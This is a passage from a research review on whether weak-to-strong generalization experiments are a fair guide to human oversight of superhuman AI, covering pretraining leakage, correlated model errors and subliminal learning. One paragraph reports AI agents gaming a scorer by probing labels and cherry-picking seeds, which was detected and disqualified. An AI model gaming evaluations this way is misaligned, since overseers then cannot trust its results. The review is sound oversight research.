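For the Gemma and Llama pair, about 95% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. The Llama student's accuracy rose to 51.1%, about 89% of the improvement achieved with correct labels, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.92. An unrelated supervisor can therefore be nearly as useful as correct labels once most of its mistakes are filtered out. Wrong labels caused the damage, rather than a general inability of Llama to learn from Gemma.

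The trust function's gains are less encouraging for human oversight, because nobody can read a person's internal activations as they can a model's. Developers would have to judge the reliability of human labels by other means, such as the rater's stated confidence or agreement between raters. In most of the experiments, filtering by the supervisor's confidence worked less well than the trust function. For the Gemma and Llama pair, filtering by the probability Gemma assigned to its own answers lowered the student's accuracy to 41.3%, below what it reached with unfiltered labels. Gains from trust functions could therefore overstate what human supervisors would achieve, whatever the student's model family.

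In chess, PGR differed widely between two same-family pairs. The supervisors first trained briefly on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers, because the pretrained models could not reliably produce valid moves. OLMo2 1B then found the best move in 28.5% of test puzzles, and Qwen3 0.6B in only 6.9%. Trained on their supervisors' unfiltered labels, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student reached 38.3% and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student reached 38.1%. Their PGRs were 0.38 and 0.95, because with correct labels the OLMo2 student reached 54.5% but the Qwen3 student only 39.9%.

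Two same-family pairs on the same task differ in PGR by 0.57, mostly because their ceilings and supervisors differ, so comparing one related pair with one unrelated pair would reveal very little. The Qwen3 result also shows that a supervisor may need little accuracy. The supervisor's wrong moves probably differed from puzzle to puzzle, so the student had no consistent wrong rule to learn, but the labels still taught it to format moves correctly.

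### What better methods change

Wen and colleagues changed the method but kept the same models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base. The rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 therefore cannot come from how closely the models are related. The experiments leave open whether the new methods would work as well with a different kind of supervisor.

Several of them rely on the student's own view of the task to decide which labels to trust:

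- One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that behaves consistently when two responses swap places. It then gives more weight to labels that agree with this direction.
- Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and combines each label with the student's own preference.
- A third, with a PGR of 0.75, favors examples whose labels the student can predict from its internal representation of the text, and trains on the best half.

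The third method would be risky if imitation saliency is a real problem, because consistent human mistakes could be easy for a superhuman model to predict from its representation of the text. The method might then keep those mistakes and discard correct labels that look unusual. The first two methods could also fail if the student represents what people would say more saliently than what is true. Strong results with a small Qwen supervisor do not rule out these failures.

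The 0.97 figure should also be treated with some caution, because the AI agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Others changed a single answer and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified entries that relied on cheating. The tests on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the methods work, since the agents had developed the methods on other tasks. However, the second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

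The unsuccessful test on Claude Sonnet 4 used the method that combines labels with the student's preferences. Those preferences were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because Wen and colleagues elicited them only by asking the model for a one-word choice between A and B. The test changed the student, the data and the training system together, so it provides no evidence about the effect of teacher and student sharing a model family. It shows that a method can lose its advantage when the student's preferences are harder to elicit, which could also happen with a superhuman model.

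Researchers could also bias a comparison of related and unrelated pairs by tuning a method on a related pair and then applying it unchanged to an unrelated one. The related pair would then have an advantage even if model family made no difference.

### The missing matched comparison

None of these experiments trains the same student once on labels from a related supervisor and once on labels from an equally accurate unrelated one. Goel and colleagues come closest, because they trained each of their three students with both kinds of supervisor on the same tasks. But they did not match the supervisors' accuracy, and their figures for individual pairs show how students resolved conflicts, not PGR.

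*CompassOPD* (2026) directly compares related and unrelated teachers. It uses on-policy distillation, in which the student, Qwen3-4B, writes its own answers and a larger model scores them word by word. One teacher is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the other is a 35-billion-parameter model from the later Qwen3.5 series, which the paper treats as a separate family although Alibaba developed both. Both teachers are stronger than the student and they are not matched for ability, so the comparison cannot show how a shared family affects weak supervision.

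One of its measurements is still useful. When three Qwen3.5 models scored the same student's answers, the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, pushed the student in the same direction as each of the two larger ones at about 70% of positions. Models of very different sizes within a family can give a student much of the same guidance. Some of that agreement must come from all three models being right about the same things, so the 70% figure doesn't measure only the family's shared mistakes. Separating those mistakes from shared correct judgments would require the same measurement for equally capable models from other families.

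## Whether the student already knew the answers from pretraining

People have posted answers online to many of the questions used in weak-to-strong experiments, so a student may outperform its supervisor simply because those answers were in its pretraining data. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. It is a reason to think current experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI, but it has little to do with whether the supervisor and student come from the same model family.

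### How human answers leak into the experiment

Suppose a science question asks which gas plants absorb, and the answer appeared many times in the student's pretraining data, in textbooks and on forums. A supervisor with 70% accuracy then labels a few thousand such questions. The labels only have to indicate that the task is to mark true answers, because the student can recall the answers from pretraining. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data of their GPT-4 models contained simple questions like those in SciQ, a science dataset they used.

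A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge may be missing from its pretraining data. For example, no web page describes a kind of security flaw that no person has noticed. The model might have learned to spot such flaws through reinforcement learning, without reading any examples of people doing so. Burns and colleagues call such knowledge "latent" and expect it to be harder to elicit, though they offer this as an intuition.

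"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports prompting results that suggest the knowledge needed for its tests was easy to elicit. On seven language tasks, it tried putting five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples can't teach a model science or social reasoning, so these models must have learned most of the answers in pretraining.

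Leakage may also have helped on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Some of the responses may have come from humans or stronger models, so the student could have learned from them what good answers look like.

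But having seen good answers doesn't guarantee a gain. The models had chess games in their pretraining data, yet PGR on chess puzzles was still close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students did worse after training on weak labels than the same model did without fine-tuning.

PGR also detects the problem imperfectly, because leaked answers raise both the student's score with weak labels and the ceiling, its score with correct labels. Suppose a supervisor scores 70% and the student knows enough to score 85%, but this knowledge is so hard to elicit that the student reaches only 75% when trained on correct labels and 74.5% when trained on weak labels. PGR is then 0.9, even though most of the student's additional knowledge stays unused.

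### Why changing the supervisor does not remove the leak

Alibaba and Meta both train their models on web text. When a Qwen model supervises a Llama model, the Llama student has still been trained on what people wrote about plants, so gains when the supervisor and student come from different developers do not rule out that the student learned the answers in pretraining. Even if related and unrelated supervisors were equally accurate, the results could be too optimistic for both.

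This problem remains when the supervisors are human. If third-grade children labeled the science questions, as Burns and colleagues suggest, the student would still have seen the answers in pretraining. Such a test could show whether children's mistakes are worse to learn from than a small model's, but not whether people could elicit knowledge that nobody has written down. To prevent the student from seeing the answers beforehand, researchers would have to change its pretraining or the task.

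### Students that had not seen the answers

Burns and colleagues tried this with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The task was to name the object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. AlexNet labeled 40,000 images, and the researchers trained a linear probe on each student's frozen features to predict those labels. They then tested the probes on another 10,000 images.

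| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 0.578 | 0.415 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, although neither had seen a class label in pretraining. Weak labels can therefore elicit knowledge that is only latent in a model, and leakage cannot explain every weak-to-strong gain. The PGRs are also similar to those that plain training produced on many of the language tasks.

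The test does not measure how much leakage adds in other experiments. Measuring that would require a second student of the same design whose pretraining included labels. The test also does not isolate the effect of model family, because AlexNet differs from the students in both architecture and training method, and no closely related supervisor taught the same students. A probe on frozen features can copy only the AlexNet mistakes that a linear combination of those features can express, so full fine-tuning might have copied more. Finally, people can name most everyday objects in photographs, and DINO had learned to group images in ways that match human categories. A superhuman model's knowledge may not match the labels people give it as closely.

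*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) studied a task on which language models beat people: judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test questions. A pretrained model reached 80% when the researchers gave it correct labels, and did equally well with labels it had generated itself. The researchers' algorithm produced those labels by searching for a logically consistent set in which the model could predict each label from the others. Prompting the model with human labels brought out less of this ability.

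This is weak evidence that human supervisors failed to elicit superhuman knowledge. The prompt had only 48 human labels, which were 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing. The blog posts also come from a widely used public dataset, which may have been in the model's pretraining data.

The self-labeling algorithm works only if the right concept is already prominent to the model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the algorithm did no better than chance. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets for such methods are too easy because they rarely contain anything more prominent to the model than the truth.

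### Why the starting point matters

Yao and colleagues model mathematically what pretraining contributes. In their model, the right answer is a direction in a space of d dimensions, where d is very large. The student is another direction, which training gradually turns, and the supervisor is a third, only partly aligned with the right answer. Pretraining means finding the direction along which unlabeled data vary most. The student then trains on a number of weak labels proportional to d.

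A student that skips pretraining starts in a random direction, which in such a space is almost at right angles to the right answer. It stays there even if its labels are correct. If pretraining instead places the student inside a region around the right answer, training keeps it there, and its average squared distance from the right answer after T steps is at most:

kᵀD₀ + (1 − kᵀ)D∞

A further term vanishes as d grows. D₀ is the squared distance from the right answer to the edge of the region, and k is slightly less than 1, so more training shifts the bound from D₀ towards the smaller value D∞. The supervisor's systematic bias keeps D∞ above zero. The theorem assumes that:

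- the task is hard, with no simple trend in the labels that a randomly started student could follow;
- the main direction in the unlabeled data stands out from the noise and lies close to the right answer;
- the supervisor's systematic bias is limited and the training steps are small.

The guarantee can establish a pretrained student's gain over its supervisor only when the supervisor lies outside the region. In that case, the student is already closer to the right answer before it sees any labels. If the supervisor is inside, the bound is too loose to establish a gain, because D∞ is at least twice the supervisor's own squared distance. In the worst case, the region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from its center for three example functions, although simulations put it at up to about 50 degrees. In one simulation, a student that started with a larger error than its supervisor still ended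 with a smaller one.

The theorem requires the pretraining data to have a structure that matches the task, as DINO's images did. It does not require the student to have seen the answers, since pretraining in this model involves no labels. The data might also have a matching structure for superhuman knowledge. But if the most prominent structure in human text is what people believe, pretraining could place the student close to the human answer and far from the true one.

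In other theories, gains arise without pretraining. Yao and colleagues acknowledge several, including one in which a larger network with random features beats a smaller one because training stops early. They argue that pretraining is what matters for language models in practice.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student learned less in pretraining. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a small subspace that contains the right direction for a task, but the student must find the direction itself from weak labels. The number of labels it needs grows with s^1.5, where s is the dimension of the subspace. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a subspace of 100 dimensions would take about 1,000 labels, and one of 10,000 dimensions would take about a million. This illustrates how a model could contain knowledge that still takes many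 labels to elicit.

However, their guarantee requires a supervisor that is already very accurate, and it doesn't ensure that the student gets closer to the right direction than the supervisor's error allows. They prove instead that the student learns the task without losing its other abilities. Human supervisors of superhuman AI may not be accurate enough for the result to apply.

### Gains over the course of pretraining

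Yao and colleagues also tested real language models at many points during pretraining. Pythia-1B supervised 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, and OLMo-1B supervised 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. The students learned to predict which of two chatbot responses was more helpful (on the HH-RLHF dataset) or more harmless (on CAI-Harmless). Each student made one pass through 4,000 examples labeled by its supervisor, and the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds.

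Students from the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia-6.9B, failed to beat their supervisors. Accuracy then rose quickly and leveled off, fluctuating from one checkpoint to the next. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition.

Those 15 checkpoints cover less than 3% of training. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000, so the first 15 end at about step 4,000. A model at that stage has barely learned the language, and would probably do badly even if trained on correct labels. The result is good evidence that a large untrained network is not a strong student, but it is little evidence about whether a well-trained student needs to have seen the answers.

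The researchers then asked what predicts a student's accuracy. For the first 50 checkpoints, they compared two measures. One was how well a linear probe trained on correct labels could read the answer from the model's activations, and the other was the model's ordinary pretraining evaluation loss. The table gives the share of variation in student accuracy that each accounts for (R²):

| | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
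|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

In three of the four cases, how well a linear probe can read the specific concept from the model predicts success better than general language ability does. This fits the idea that weak labels elicit knowledge the student already has. But the main text describes the students as linear heads on frozen models. If so, the students were themselves a kind of linear probe, and some of the correlation follows from the design.

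More pretraining does not always improve generalization. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that some intermediate checkpoints generalize better than the final one on the paper's own tests.

Both supervisors came from the student's family, so the study cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of shared origins. It also cannot separate leaked answers from latent structure, because later checkpoints have more of both. It supports the view that these experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI only if a superhuman model's pretraining leaves the relevant concept as hard to read as it was in those early checkpoints. In that case, human labels will probably elicit little from the model.

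### Abilities learned through reinforcement learning

Burns and colleagues studied models that had only been pretrained. Developers now routinely add large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. If this training gives models abilities that were never shown in human text, they will have the kind of latent knowledge that current experiments miss because of pretraining leakage.

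Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. One common test gives the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. If training adds no new abilities, the original model should catch up when it has enough attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found this with Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but the original model solved more of the problems when each model had 64 attempts.

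*KARL* (2026) found the opposite on tasks where a model acts as an agent to find information. The trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint and improved results on school mathematics with both one and 32 attempts. These results make it likely that some training goes beyond what the original model could readily do. But a model that fails 16 times might succeed on the hundredth attempt, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) cautions that a higher score alone is not proof of a new ability.

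The closest evidence on weak labels comes from Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They used reinforcement learning to train models on subjects that pretraining covers to different degrees, replacing some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics, which is common in pretraining data, and in science, which is moderately covered. On puzzles about graphs and grids, which are rare in pretraining data, performance was worse with 50% wrong labels. The subjects also differ in other ways, and the graph experiments used larger models and fewer training problems.

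A more controlled experiment started from Llama 3.2 3B, which learned poorly from wrong labels in mathematics. The researchers trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions that reached correct answers. After both steps, it learned well even with 70% wrong labels. At that noise level, the worked solutions without the extra text produced no meaningful improvement, and the extra text followed by training on final solutions alone produced only a modest one. Preparation before reinforcement learning therefore causally affects how much a model can learn from bad labels. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) offers similar evidence from training with no labels, which often left weaker models worse than when they started.

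Llama succeeded only after preparation that used correct worked solutions, which people overseeing a superhuman model would not have for problems only that model can solve. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model had already solved at least once in 16 attempts, so even their hardest subject did not test knowledge far beyond what the model had.

None of these experiments first gives a model a new ability through reinforcement learning and then tries to elicit it with weak labels, so it remains untested whether such abilities are harder to elicit than those learned in pretraining. They could be harder to elicit if a model learns to produce working code without forming a clear internal concept of safe code, which is what a human overseer would want to ask about. They could also be easier, because a model that repeatedly checked its own solutions during training may represent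 correctness more clearly than one trained only on text about it.

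## How shared origins make models err alike and pass on traits

The argument that these experiments understate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI assumes that related models get the same questions wrong, while the argument that they overstate it assumes that a related model's labels are unusually easy to learn from. Researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of models, so the first assumption can be tested. The most relevant research on the second shows that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait.

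### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison of models' errors. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's, with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. This measure excludes questions that both got right, so two models don't look alike merely because both are accurate.

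If models picked among the wrong answers at random, two models that both answered wrongly would agree 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, and a third of the time on Helm, where every question has four. They actually agreed an average of 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and measured how strongly the models' departures from human ratings correlated with each other.

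They then used regression to estimate how much each shared property adds when the others stay fixed. The last row of the table combines their coefficients for accuracy (on the résumés, agreement with human ratings):

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Added by a shared developer | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Added by a shared architecture | 0.076 | – | – |
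| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.086 |

Models from the same developer agree more, but most of the agreement also appears between models from different developers. On Helm, higher accuracy in both models adds about six times as much agreement as a shared developer does, and on the résumés the developer effect could be due to chance.

The effect is larger in the Hugging Face data, where a shared developer and architecture together add 14 percentage points. But many models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of other people's models, so two with the same architecture may also have inherited the same weights. Models of different sizes that started from separate random weights have less in common. Models from different developers can also be closely related. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87%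 of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

This measure doesn't quite fit weak-to-strong experiments. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the measure should capture whether they miss the same questions. A measure in an appendix fits better because it counts identical wrong answers as a share of the questions that at least one of the two models missed. For an unrelated pair, this share was about 0.24 on both leaderboards. A shared developer added 0.079 on Hugging Face and 0.026 on Helm.

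*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) used a similar measure on models that label documents, which is close to a weak supervisor's job. In one task, when at least one model in a pair misclassified a document, both did so 52% of the time, on average across pairs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%.

### Stronger models err more alike

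A comparison of 130 models by Goel and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not be enough to avoid it.

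If unrelated models already make many of the same mistakes, sharing a family can add fewer. A small supervisor's main disadvantage may then be that it is a language model, whoever developed it. Replacing a Llama supervisor with a Qwen one would change little, but a person might still make different mistakes. Current experiments would still understate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI, but the shared family would have little to do with it.

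In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a finer measure of how closely models are related than whether they share a developer. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses of each pair of models together. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. They corrected for how often each model used particular characters, so that the measure reflected the order of the characters.

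Pairs that wrote less alike by this measure also gave fewer of the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and agreement on wrong answers was −0.22, after controlling for similarity of meaning, the two models' average ability and the gap in their ability. The correlation was weak but negative on all ten benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike.

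Only three of the study's 703 model pairs were close relatives, too few to estimate a family effect. The study does show that some pairs of unrelated models are more alike than others, which sorting pairs only into "same family" and "different family" hides.

### Small and large members of one family

A weak-to-strong experiment pairs a weaker model with a stronger one, but these comparisons of model errors mostly involve models of similar strength. Goel and colleagues compared models only within accuracy groups. Kim and colleagues chose their Hugging Face models from the 500 most accurate of about 2,000.

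Results for equally strong models do not carry over to unequal ones, because a gap in accuracy limits how much the two models' mistakes can overlap. Two models with 70% accuracy that fail on the same questions have an error consistency of 1. If a supervisor with 70% accuracy teaches a student that would reach 85% when fully elicited, their error consistency can be at most 0.58, which occurs when the supervisor makes every one of the student's mistakes. If the student would reach 95%, the maximum is 0.22.

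In Kim and colleagues' regression on Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers fell by about two percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in size between two models. However, the regression assumes that a shared developer adds the same amount of agreement whether the models are close in size or far apart, so it cannot show whether that effect shrinks as the gap widens.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) has the closest data on families of mixed sizes. It tested 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on estimating quantities that nobody is likely to know exactly. For each question, it measured how many orders of magnitude a model's answers were too high or too low on average. These errors correlated at 0.833 between models from the same family and 0.825 between other pairs, a difference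 that could easily be chance. The correlation was 0.871 between models of the same generation and 0.824 between the rest, so generation may matter more than the family name. That would be another reason not to treat Qwen1.5 and Qwen3 as close relatives.

A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate all of these correlations. With more robust methods, the average across all pairs falls from 0.83 to about 0.65.

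In the earlier example, a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a student with 85% answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If being related raised the correlation between their errors by 0.008, as in the comparison of families, they would share about one more mistake. If it raised the correlation by 0.047, as for models of the same generation, they would share about eight more. The difference that Shi and colleagues measured between human and model errors corresponds to about 31 shared mistakes. The conversion is rough because errors in numerical estimates are not the same as wrong yes-or-no answers, but whether the supervisor is a person or a model appears to matter much more than whether a model supervisor is related to the student.

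Fortuna and Bertalanič also caution that correlated errors need not come from shared knowledge. A badly worded question or a mistake in the answer key can cause every model to be marked wrong. People would be marked wrong on many of the same questions, so that part of the overlap would give human supervisors no advantage.

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared small and large models from BERT, an early family of language models, question by question. The largest model was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the smallest across three tasks. But it was worse on at least 1–4% of the questions, even after accounting for random variation in training.

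A small relative can therefore have some complementary knowledge. The BERT figure is similar to the 2.9% of questions that only the supervisor got right in the weak-to-strong experiment by Goel and colleagues, where most pairs were unrelated. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2.9% includes answers the supervisor got right by luck and the BERT figure is a minimum. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that a small relative has much less complementary knowledge than a small model from another developer.

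In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), one model judged 300 claims from a fixed set of evidence, while an "auditor" model checked evidence to reach a separate verdict on each claim. Replacing the auditor with a larger model, or with one from another family, did not make its verdicts any more independent of the judge's. But every model read the same evidence, so misleading passages could have caused some of the shared mistakes.

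Together, these studies only weakly support the premise that models from one family share mistakes. Models from the same family probably make somewhat more similar mistakes than other models do, but this extra overlap is usually small compared with the mistakes all language models share. Nobody has measured the extra overlap for the very large size gaps that best represent people overseeing superhuman AI.

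### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shared origins could also affect what a student learns from its supervisor's labels. The labels in the weak-to-strong experiments so far are just the supervisor's answers to questions, but training on a model's output can transmit more than the output appears to contain. This is called subliminal learning.

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe the procedure:

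1. Researchers give a model a preference, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal, and it names owls more often than before.

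Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this network, the teacher, had extra outputs that played no part in learning the digits. A student network with the same starting weights was trained only to reproduce those extra outputs on images of random noise. It learned something about recognizing digits without seeing a digit or label.

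A short calculation shows why common starting weights matter. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀, and acquiring the preference changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects each output. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step points the same way as Δ, multiply the two together:

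Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student's weights move towards the teacher's or at worst sideways. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers carry meaningful associations, such as a cat lover's fondness for nine because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights, then made both teacher and student from the noisy model. The noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, though it should have weakened the effect if meaningful associations carried the preference. This suggests that the student picks up much of the preference because its network has the same accidental quirks as the teacher's.

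People share no network weights with a language model, so their labels could not carry signals of this kind. If gains in same-family experiments depended on such signals, those experiments would be a poor guide to human oversight.

### Which shared origins matter

Models in the same family are not usually copies of each other, so it matters how much of the effect remains when they share less. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested this with variants of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that share starting weights, data order, both or neither. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, then trained each student on 10,000 number lists from a teacher. They trained control students on lists from a model without the added preference.

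A run counted as clear transfer only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did for the same pair of models. By chance, usually no more than about 4% of runs would meet this standard. The "median effect" in the table is the increase in the animal's probability, in percentage points, among the runs that met it:

| Teacher and student | Clear transfer, all animals | Median effect, all animals | Clear transfer, dog only | Median effect, dog only |
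|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models | 97% | 35.3 | 96% | 49.0 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 54% | 10.4 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 28% | 3.3 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 14% | 5.6 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million) | – | – | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | – | – | 14% | 2.5 |

The dog columns give the fairest comparison because a preference for dogs was the only one tested across different sizes and architectures. Changing the data order alone cut the median effect from 49.0 to 10.4 points, and the median was 1.9 points between models of different sizes. Some transfer occurred in every row, so none of these shared properties is strictly necessary for transfer. But more than four fifths of the runs between different sizes showed no clear transfer, and the median excludes those runs.

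In a weak-to-strong experiment, the signal would have to pass from the small model to the large one. The median effect in that direction was only 0.9 points when the two models had the same data order and 1.4 when they did not, and sharing the order had no significant benefit. Pythia models are unusually closely matched, so the effect seems to be small between models that are merely from the same family.

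In the OLMo models, identical pairs again showed the largest effect, with a median of 9.6 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 points when the starting weights, the training text or both differed. Unlike in Pythia, sharing starting weights gave no detectable advantage when the training text differed, so the importance of each shared property may vary between model families.

The results also depend on the kind of label. In a second set of experiments, the student generated its own text, and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Using the same model as teacher and student then gave no consistent advantage. Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to models with up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to another copy of itself.

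The preference passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter model mainly through words for animals, which are ordinary content. The teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, removing these names from the training signal eliminated almost all the transfer. The result therefore doesn't show that small models can easily send hidden signals to larger relatives.

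The supervisors in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments also supplied probabilities, but only for "yes" and "no". A Pythia teacher supplies a probability for each of about 50,000 words and word fragments at every point in the text. Yes-or-no labels therefore leave much less room for a preference to pass to the student unnoticed.

### Why easier transmission cuts both ways

A strong hidden signal could make weak-to-strong results either too optimistic or too pessimistic. A related supervisor would look better than an equally accurate person if the signal carried useful skills, and worse if it carried the supervisor's mistakes.

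Useful skills can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then answered instructions unrelated to counting. Another copy of the original model trained on those answers. It became better at counting letters than a control student, which scored 26.6%, but remained far below its teacher. A student based on a different model, NVIDIA's Nemotron, gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

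A student with the same starting weights as its weak supervisor might likewise absorb some of what the supervisor learned from correct labels, beyond the answers in the supervisor's own labels. A student trained on human labels would not get this benefit, so the experiment would overstate how well people could oversee superhuman AI.

But the Qwen teacher was much better at counting letters than its student, whereas a weak supervisor is worse at its task than the fully elicited student. Fine-tuning also gives the supervisor misleading shortcuts and mistaken rules, and the calculation above applies to these as much as to useful skills, since Δ includes every change to the weights. A closely related student could therefore pick them up from the supervisor's labels when it would not from a person's, and the experiment would then understate what people could achieve.

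None of these studies measured which effect is larger in a weak-to-strong experiment. The difference may not matter much for two sizes trained from separate random weights. Even when researchers deliberately implanted a preference for dogs in the small model, the typical successful run raised the large model's probability for dogs by only about one percentage point. Hidden signals are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gains in the 2023 experiments, whose models differed in size.

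Signals might pass more easily between closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B that was cut down from it, than between two sizes of Pythia. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* did not test a pair of this kind. Until somebody does, results from such pairs are a less reliable guide to human oversight than results from models trained separately, and the direction of any error is unknown.

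## Evidence from human supervisors

Models from different developers share many of their mistakes, so a small supervisor may differ from a person mainly because it is a model, rather than because it comes from the same family as the student. People may get different questions wrong than a small model does, and a strong student may learn their mistakes more or less easily than a small model's. Researchers have studied both possibilities, but they have rarely compared training a strong model on human labels with training it on a model's labels for the same task.

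### Which questions people and models get wrong

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed error consistency to find out whether people and image classifiers fail on the same pictures. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car or dog. Neural networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these, the scores were:

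| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was modeled on the primate visual system, yet its mistakes closely matched an ordinary network's and hardly resembled a person's. The test pictures probably exaggerate the difference, because networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture while people go by shape. However, the overlap between people's mistakes and networks' mistakes was also close to zero on line drawings.

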